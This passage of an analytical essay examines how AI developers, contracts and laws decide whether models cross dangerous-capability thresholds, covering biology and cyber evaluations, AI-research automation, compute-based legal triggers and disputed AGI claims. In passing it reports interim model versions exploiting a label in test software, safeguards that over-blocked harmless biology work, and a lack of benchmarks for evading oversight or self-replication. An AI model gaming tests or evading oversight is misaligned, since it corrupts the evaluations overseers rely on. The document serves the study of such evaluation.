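| Anthropic, AI research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress |

The CB-2 threshold includes an unusually exact human comparison. It describes a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, but lacks a kind of expert of whom there are perhaps a few hundred worldwide. Anthropic asks what this team could do with the model that it couldn't do with the best AI of 2023. If each model were compared with the previous year's instead, its contribution could look small even as the total help became enormous.

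"Meaningful", "significantly", "many" and some other words in the table are much less exact. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much can depend on them. The company judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not reached CB-2. The two judgments are compatible, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing the experts the team lacks, but a reader who saw only the first would probably expect the model to have reached CB-2.

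Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Fredkin Prize for computer chess, by contrast, named only a test. A threshold defined by harm rather than by a test stays relevant after a benchmark is saturated, but the developer has to judge whether a model has crossed it.

Both companies have also changed their rules as their models approached the thresholds. Anthropic published a clearer definition of its AI research threshold in April 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further updates to the thresholds for AI research and new weapons. OpenAI began rewriting its framework after Astra approached the Critical level in cybersecurity, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Vague wording causes little trouble until a model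 comes near the threshold, so these changes may be innocent, but rewriting a threshold at that point could also let a developer avoid crossing it.

### Declaring too early or too late

A developer that declares a threshold crossed too early burdens its customers with needless restrictions. One that declares it too late leaves a dangerous model without enough protection. Suppose $p$ is the probability that the model has the capability, $C$ is the cost of needless precautions and $L$ is the expected loss from going without necessary ones. Precautions are worth their cost when $pL$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, or

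$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If the loss from a missed danger would be 99 times the cost of unneeded precautions, the developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1 percent. It may therefore make sense to treat a model as dangerous while believing that it probably isn't. Nobody knows these quantities well, and the calculation assumes that the precautions work, but it shows why being unable to rule out a danger can be enough reason to act.

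Acting early has drawbacks. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including the defence of computer systems and some tasks with no obvious connection to security. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85 percent because it was blocking too much harmless work, though Anthropic still barred areas such as virology and toxicology. A developer can correct this kind of mistake within months.

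It may not be able to correct the opposite mistake, particularly if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run the model. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This shows that the concern isn't purely hypothetical, though it doesn't show how much help the scientists got.

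Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a reasonable argument for common rules, but every developer can also use it as an excuse to wait for the others.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. OpenAI uses a set of 322 questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and Anthropic uses the test as evidence about CB-1.

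SecureBio's 36 virology experts averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI set its pass mark at 31 percent, an estimate of the 80th-percentile expert score, and Astra scored 55.8 percent. A question counts as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly, which makes both scores look low and the difference between them look large. Someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80 percent of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only $0.8^7$, or 21 percent, of the time. With 92 percent accuracy per statement, that rises to 56 percent. Astra's lead over the experts is large, but it doesn't mean that Astra knows two and a half times as much.

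Some developers use only part of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions but leaves out the 172 that need images. Experts scored 21.1 percent on the rest. According to the report, the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

OpenAI combines the VCT with three other tests to decide whether a model has reached the High level. Astra refuses to answer some questions because OpenAI trained it to, so the company also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct.

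| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Mistakes in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that people gain mainly through practice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two tests by its ordinary score and three by the adjusted score, which counts every refusal as correct. The test it passes only by the adjusted score has 60 questions, and the percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. To reach the 80 percent needed to pass, Astra would have needed 10 right answers among the 16 questions it refused. Guessing among the four options on each would have given it about four. But it was right on 86 percent of the questions it answered, so it would probably have passed unless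 the refused questions were much harder. The adjusted score is an upper bound, which suits a company that wants to avoid missing a danger.

None of these tests measures whether a beginner with Astra's help would succeed in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this with earlier models. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. The group without AI could search the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

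Almost no one completed the core sequence of tasks: about four people (5.2 percent) in the group with AI and about five (6.6 percent) in the other group. In a further analysis that pooled the individual tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could plausibly have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was.

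The models of the time already beat experts on several biology benchmarks, which is consistent with the trial's results. A benchmark gives the model a complete, well-written question, whereas a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks don't test whether novices can get expert-level help from a model or apply it over a long project.

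The trial could also have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a standard significance test on groups of this size would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time. The result is good evidence against an enormous effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. It also can't rule out uplift from later models, which know more and may be better at getting the relevant details from a confused beginner. Developers had already released stronger models by the time the results came out in February 2026, and any trial that takes months will have this problem.

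The models in the trial had expert-level scores but gave novices no clear benefit, which counts against treating a high benchmark score as proof of danger. The VCT is much more useful for ruling out a dangerous capability in weak models than for establishing one in strong models. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as High is therefore a precaution, and the company says further laboratory studies might change it.

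To judge whether Astra had reached the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests in which a model must predict unpublished or held-back laboratory results, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra failed all four, but OpenAI calls most of the pass marks preliminary. On the closest test, Astra scored 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600, and it would have passed with an equally defensible mark of 0.5.

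A low score doesn't always mean that a model lacks a capability. In a test that OpenAI is retiring, Astra had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without knowing that exactly one would. It scored zero, although picking one at random would be right a fifth of the time. OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had learned from a label left in the test software that there was only one right answer. Astra's zero may therefore be due more to choosing the wrong number of proteins than to a lack of biological knowledge.

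### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Evaluators can test cyberattacks more directly, because a computer can simulate the target. Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Its published estimates of how long a human expert would need range from 14 to 20 hours. Unlike separate exercises, this test shows whether a model can connect many stages without help. It doesn't show whether the model could defeat the best-defended real systems, which is what OpenAI's Critical threshold requires.

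OpenAI's assessment of Astra changed in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 18 August, it described "preliminary evidence" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, it said it believed Astra did.

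The main consequences came with the first announcement. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, isolated its testing environments and began monitoring the model wherever it could act on its own, including during training. If the company had waited for proof, Astra would have spent those 25 days under weaker controls. The later verdict mostly affected the conditions for release.

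Some of the evidence for the verdict is stronger than the rest. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different old flaw from memory. Its 39 percent score on OpenAI's version with newer flaws is a better indication of how well it can exploit unfamiliar ones.

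The expert-led tests are more convincing. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal and the usual research tools but no ideas or advice. After 29 hours it had broken into a widely used browser, but the specialists then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the normal protections. Astra broke into the official version after another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

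Irregular, a security company that tests AI systems, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and some of its successes affected browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of tests used different targets and conditions, and OpenAI's let Astra run up to 64 helper agents and use the web. The companies may also define "hardened" differently.

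OpenAI was right not to wait for more successes before deciding that its model had reached the threshold, although a strict reader could say that the company hasn't shown everything the threshold requires. Two successes in its laboratory are hardly "many" critical systems, and they don't cover flaws of "all severity levels". But a model that can break into two well-defended products without guidance can probably break into others, and wrongly deciding that it was below the threshold could do great harm.

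### Measuring the automation of AI research

Developers worry about AI that can do AI research because it could speed up progress towards every other dangerous capability. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. It compares that speed both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models.

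The policy defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one. Suppose computing power and better methods together normally make training nine times as effective in a year. At the doubled rate, training would become $9^2$, or 81, times as effective in a year, not 18 times. Anthropic adds that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

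In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judges that the model is "not close to substituting" for its research staff and doesn't cross the threshold for acceleration. But in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

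A rough calculation shows how both can be true. If Claude's 26 percent of the work took no time at all, and the rest went on as before, the whole would speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26}\approx 1.35$$

For the work to go twice as fast by this route, half of it would have to take no time. The calculation overstates the speedup from Claude, because Claude's work takes time and people still supervise it. It could also understate Claude's effect by leaving out experiments that the company would never have given to a person but could run with cheap AI labour.

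Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. If they somewhat overrate Claude's role, the 26 percent figure is too high. A constant bias would hardly explain the rise from below 1 percent, though a change of rating model might explain part of it. Having people outside the company rate a sample would help settle this. The index can rise early enough to serve as a warning, whereas the official threshold, a sustained doubling of progress, might become clear only some time after the doubling began.

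OpenAI's measures also seem inconsistent, but a system can be an "automated research intern" and still fall short of High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's system card of 3 September puts Astra below High. Three days later, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2025 version of its framework sets High at the equivalent of giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. People also still direct the intern's work. Help Net Security, reporting on the announcement, noted that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

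Astra's test results are also mixed. It solved 78 percent of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had each taken experienced staff hours or days. It also improved the training of a small language model more than Sol did, but OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show it could design and run the training of a leading one. Choosing a good question and judging the results is a separate skill, and its absence was the main failing of the AI-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues gave to expert reviewers.

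A test based on the pace of progress also needs an agreed measure of overall capability. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on common limits, with *perplexity* as one of the measures, as described in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $q_i$ to the token that actually comes next at each of $N$ positions, its perplexity is

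$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity can keep falling after models reach near-top scores on ordinary benchmarks. But it doesn't directly show what a model can do, and further training may make a model much better at research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other tests, and wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

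### Asking the staff

When a model has saturated the benchmarks, a developer can ask the people who use it every day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of employees. None of the 16 who took part thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

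Unlike most outsiders, these employees knew the work and had seen the model fail at it. The question also matched the policy at the time, which set the threshold at an entry-level researcher. The present threshold concerns the whole research staff, so a unanimous "no" to that question would be even stronger evidence that a model had not reached it.

Sixteen people are a small sample, however. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, a result of none out of 16 would be compatible with up to 17 percent of the staff disagreeing. The respondents also worked for a company with a financial interest in the answer, and some may have known what a "yes" would lead to. People surveyed about their productivity can also misjudge it. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them about 19 percent slower.

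The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model with its existing protections. But he warned that the decision process "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. He was right to judge the decision and the process separately. A survey can support an obvious "no", but if five of the 16 had said "yes", Anthropic would have needed another way to find out who was right. It could make surveys more informative by asking the same questions about each model, keeping the answers anonymous, and having staff predict how the model would do on specific projects, then checking the predictions.

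### What developers should report

Outsiders can judge a threshold decision only if the developer publishes enough about it. For chemical and biological benchmarks, *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists what a report should contain. Its authors consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Besides the details of human baselines, the standard covers:

- the threat that the test relates to, and the results that would rule the capability in or out
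- the number and type of questions, with an example, and how graders marked the answers
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the methods of elicitation
- average or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs and results under other conditions
- the overall verdict, the evidence that would overturn it and whether the developer fixed those conditions beforehand
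- predictions about models in the near future, the time available to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements

If publishing a detail could help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body instead and include that body's statement in the report. The standard covers only the reporting, so a developer could comply fully and still have used a poor test.

The comparison of three model reports from spring 2025 found uneven compliance, and the biology part of Astra's card is also uneven. It explains the threats, gives the number of questions and the pass mark for each test for High, and shows how refusals change the scores. It also includes SecureBio's separate results and states that two tests may be saturated. But its text gives no margins of error or number of runs for the High tests, and it doesn't give the number of experts behind the 80 percent baseline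 on the test of practical knowledge. It does give that number for the test on unpublished procedures. There were 12 experts, so the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people.

Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a smaller omission. It didn't mention that CAIS, an outside organisation, had contributed to the virology evaluation until Anthropic added this two days after publication. STREAM notes that developers often prepare these reports under commercial deadlines, which makes such omissions more likely.

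OpenAI based the pass marks for the new Critical tests on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The most important gap in its account is that it doesn't say in the card whether it set those marks before it saw Astra's scores. Astra's failure to reach them is a real test result only if it did, because otherwise the company could have placed the marks, even without meaning to, just above what its model had achieved.

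## When contracts, laws and public claims rest on the verdict

OpenAI's pass marks for Astra determined which safety rules the company applied to its own model. Other verdicts on AI systems determine what one company owes another, which legal duties a developer has, or whose reputation improves. The people who make or influence those verdicts often gain or lose from them.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

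When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to fund its research. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows this clause through seven years of announcements and points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition of AGI than the only public one, in OpenAI's charter, which was about outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

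In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had adopted a financial test in an unpublished agreement the year before. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement kept a condition much like the charter's and added that the systems must generate maximum returns of about $100 billion for early investors. In the passage Willison quotes from The Information, the systems need only "have the ability to generate" those profits. The two versions could lead to very different dates for reaching AGI. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so meeting a test of actual profits would take years, while a company could claim the ability to earn them based on a forecast.

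Profit is useful in a contract because accountants can audit it, unlike general intelligence, but it is a poor measure of ability. If two companies had equally capable systems, a price war might keep one of them from reaching $100 billion while the other succeeded. A narrow system that only designed profitable drugs could also earn that much, which is presumably why the agreement reportedly kept the other condition. The profit condition makes more sense as a way to ensure that investors got their money before their rights ended.

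Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would declare this too early (Fortune, 2025). Under the agreement OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. The announcement didn't name the panel's members, specify who would choose them, or give a definition of AGI for them to apply.

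The new agreement also reduced what depended on the declaration, and a further amendment in April 2026 reduced it again.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technical progress |
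| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

Under the October terms, the two companies had opposite interests in the panel's answer. If OpenAI's revenue share came to $5 billion a year, a panel that verified AGI two years earlier than another panel would have saved OpenAI $10 billion. The two panels might have had the same test results but disagreed about what "most" work means.

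In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) published amended terms that mention neither AGI nor the panel. Under these terms, payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison interprets that phrase as the end of the AGI clause and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion.

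These terms appear to still be in force. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported in July that the companies had revised their partnership again, but the loss of exclusive rights in its headline was already part of the April amendment. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that the company has royalty-free access to a frontier model until 2032 and plans to "exploit it".

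Willison is right that the payments and the exclusive rights no longer depend on AGI. The rights to research methods are less clear. The April statement doesn't cover them, so the October rule might still be in the unpublished contract, in which case a verified declaration of AGI could end those rights before 2030. Even so, far less money depended on the term when OpenAI's president used it in September 2026 than would have a year earlier.

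### Why European law counts computing operations

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These developers must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In practice, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The developer must then notify the European Commission, but may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based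 on criteria that include benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it.

Developers can estimate the number of operations before they start training. For a standard language model with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens, the usual approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens gives a $C$ of $9\times 10^{24}$, just under the European threshold, and using 20 trillion tokens raises it to $1.2\times 10^{25}$, just over. Because a developer can calculate $C$ from the planned model size and data, it can prepare for its legal duties months before anyone can test the model.

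Counting training compute also avoids most of the choices that make test results disputable. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness and the reasoning effort, but its training compute was the same in every run. A model can't lower the figure by deliberately doing badly, though a developer could misreport it.

The count measures the computing used to train a model, but the law is concerned with what the model can do. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that took $10^{26}$ operations would take $3.7\times 10^{24}$ three years later, and a model with that ability would fall below the European threshold. A developer can also get more ability than the count suggests by training a small model on the answers of a large one, or by letting a model use more computing when it answers. A bad model, meanwhile, still crosses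 the threshold if a company uses enough computing to train it.

The Act handles this reasonably well by making the threshold a presumption. The threshold determines who has to come forward, and either side can then bring other evidence. The Commission can also change the threshold as the technology develops.

### Benchmarks for the law's own categories

Using benchmarks to designate a model works only if they cover the dangers that worry legislators. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) mapped 194,955 benchmark questions to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, which are central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Scores on those benchmarks therefore give regulators no direct evidence about any of the three.

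The finding covers only a particular set of benchmarks. Developers and government institutes also run specialised tests outside that set, such as OpenAI's tests of whether Astra can fix bugs in the company's research code. Some abilities are also hard to assess with written questions. For example, testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer requires observing it in a closed network. Prandi and colleagues used a language model to sort the questions, so the exact counts depend on how that model classified them. Still, anyone who hopes to apply the law using the scores that companies usually publish will face the gap they found.

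Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own scientific service, reviewed about 100 studies in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025). They found poor documentation, contamination, weak construct validity and noise mistaken for real differences. They also found that commercial competition shapes the tests by rewarding high scores above most other things.

A legal trigger would reverse that last incentive. A company's marketing department wants the highest score a model can get, but if a score above some line brought expensive duties, its legal department would want the lowest score it could defend. For Astra, marketing would cite 99.9 percent and legal would cite 62.7 percent, or 17.5 percent with low reasoning effort. All three are real results from ARC Prize. A law that relied on a benchmark would have to specify the harness, the reasoning effort and the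 number of tries, and keep revising them as models changed.

### Adding the size of the company

California and New York use both computing and money to decide which rules apply to AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets a computing threshold ten times higher than the European one and reserves its strictest requirements for companies with large revenues. New York's legislature originally used training spending of $100 million to decide which developers its RAISE Act covered, but the final version uses revenue, as California's law does.

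| Law | Training operations | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$, as a presumption | No minimum |
| California | More than $10^{26}$, including later fine-tuning | More than $500 million in annual revenue for the fullest duties |
| New York, final version | More than $10^{26}$ | More than $500 million in annual revenue |

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about $3.6\times 10^{25}$ operations. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission but would have no duties under either state's law, regardless of its revenue.

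Revenue is simple to check, and a revenue threshold spares universities and young companies the cost of compliance. But low revenue doesn't make a developer's model less dangerous. A lab with billions from investors and no product could train one of the world's most capable models and avoid the most extensive requirements. In California it would still face some requirements, such as reporting critical safety incidents, because those apply to every developer above the computing threshold.

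A capability trigger is the only kind based directly on the danger, so it would apply even to a small model that had a very dangerous capability. But someone has to measure the capability. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed the company's thresholds, and a court would need far more precision than a company's internal policy does.

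The best arrangement is probably to use computing power to decide which developers must test, and capability to decide what protections they need. California's law partly does this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities, and by penalising those who don't follow their own framework. But each developer chooses its own thresholds, so two companies with equally dangerous models could have different obligations.

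### "AGI has arrived"

No law or contract required anyone to decide in September 2026 whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. The argument began at OpenAI's press briefing on 3 September, where the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. AGI Society quotes a more definite statement from his interview with the newsletter Stratechery: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

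Three days after the briefing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) reports that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI" and whose company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's campus there. Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more processors to come. Fortune (2026) reports that an earlier post, which he deleted, had put the number at 300,000.

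It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. According to TechSpot (2026), he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw the first time. One product's popularity and another's test results are different kinds of evidence, and a definition of AGI that both could satisfy would have to be very loose.

Supporters included the chief executive of a cryptocurrency company, who called Huang the "most credible referee". Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang did, since every company that believes the claim has a reason to buy more chips. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Marcus also has a stake, as a prominent critic with a public bet on the subject. His better reply was to point to the ten tasks in that bet, which anyone can check.

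ARC Prize, which had the most relevant evidence, declined to endorse the claim of AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. It found that Astra had surpassed people in one kind of efficiency, using 51.7 percent fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline in its run at maximum effort. ARC Prize called the result a step change. But it had warned at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it held to that view because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

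ARC Prize gave its warning before any model did well, so critics can't fairly accuse it of moving the goalposts. Its position is still a little awkward, because if a perfect score on a test designed to show the remaining gap between AI and AGI leaves that gap open, the test must have measured only part of it. ARC Prize accepts this and is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's launch announcement also included praise from the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, who called Astra the best model it had ever tested. A reader could easily take that for agreement with Brockman.

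Independent researchers were mostly sceptical. Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI", and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because of the word "general". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her argument is persuasive against Brockman and Huang, but it is better support for the conclusion that nobody can say whether Astra is AGI than for the conclusion that it isn't.

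OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

People in this dispute often seemed to contradict one another when they were actually answering different questions. Better evidence would settle their factual disagreements, but others would remain even if everyone agreed on every result.

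| Disagreement | What it concerns | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does Astra fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do? | Fact | Giving both the same tasks |
| Has any system managed one of Marcus's ten tasks? | Fact | A documented success |
| Is 62.7 or 99.9 percent the better measure of Astra? | Test | Agreement on what the score is for |
| Do fixed puzzles show an ability to cope with open-ended work? | Test | Checking whether scores predict success at such work |
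| Does AGI require doing most paid work, or learning as efficiently as people? | Definition | Nothing except a choice |
| Must AGI match an average person, an expert or everyone? | Definition | Nothing except a choice |

Some apparent factual disputes are misunderstandings. Live Science describes the harness behind Astra's 99.9 percent as proprietary and closed to rival developers. It also reports that researchers attributed the model's record scores to "heavy prompt optimization". But the harness relies on OpenAI's own memory features, and ARC Prize's testing code is open to inspection. Live Science also treats Astra's flat result on the Artificial Analysis index as contradicting OpenAI's claims, but Astra moved ahead of its predecessor when Artificial Analysis revised the index within days of the launch.

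People can agree on a test result and still disagree about whether it meets ARC Prize's definition, because the word "efficiently" can refer to actions or money. Astra was about twice as efficient as people in actions, but its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so by this rough comparison Astra cost about 27 times as much per game. ARC Prize has good reasons to count actions, since prices fall and the benchmark is about learning. But someone who wants to know whether Astra can replace a worker should consider both measures.

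Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, handled the problem better than most in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Before judging Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, he defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledged that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, and concluded that the model was "almost" AGI because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

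His evidence was a series of impressive demonstrations, with no comparison to human experts doing the same work. In one, he asked the model to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. It screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to find construction projects that equipment sellers could bid on. His review was written before the model's launch, so it couldn't establish whether the business would make any money. Readers can at least see which part of the claim lacks evidence, which they couldn't do with "AGI has arrived".

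In November the same argument resumed, this time over superintelligence. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Two days later Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that his post neither named a model nor gave specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

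NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes three users who disagreed with LeCun. One pointed out that the 17-year-old also had 17 years of earlier training, a fair objection to counting only the 20 hours. Another replied that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Some do, in some places, but LeCun was talking about driving everywhere. The third said LeCun sounded like someone mocking ChatGPT in 2024 because it couldn't count the Rs in "strawberry". Musk and LeCun could both be right about the facts. If mathematicians confirm the proof and Claude contributed the difficult ideas, it would show superhuman ability in at least one part of mathematics but nothing about driving. Whether superintelligence has to include driving is a matter of definition.

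### Who pays for the tests and who writes them

Musk was replying to the commentator Liv Boeree, who had joked that a question about the zeros of a function now affected the valuation of a trillion-dollar company. It matters who owns the tests when their results can affect that much money.

The best-known dispute over ownership concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024. In December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2 percent. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the work. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about the funding.

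Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that this had been a mistake. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have pressed harder to be open with its contributors. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch was keeping a separate set of problems to check the results.

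The funding alone isn't evidence that o3's score was inflated. Access to the problems is a more serious concern, because a company could keep its promise not to train on them and still use them to choose among versions of a model. The chosen version's score would then be partly luck, as with Meta's 27 versions of Llama 4. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10 percent. Differences between the tests could explain the gap with OpenAI's December score, which many people took as proof of cheating. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably used more computing, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. Later results make privileged access look less important. Anthropic didn't commission the problems, yet its Claude Fable 5.1 solved 78 percent of the hardest tier, even by the lower of OpenAI's two figures.

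The mathematicians had a separate grievance, which would stand whatever the score. Some of them might have refused to help a company test its products, but they never had the choice.

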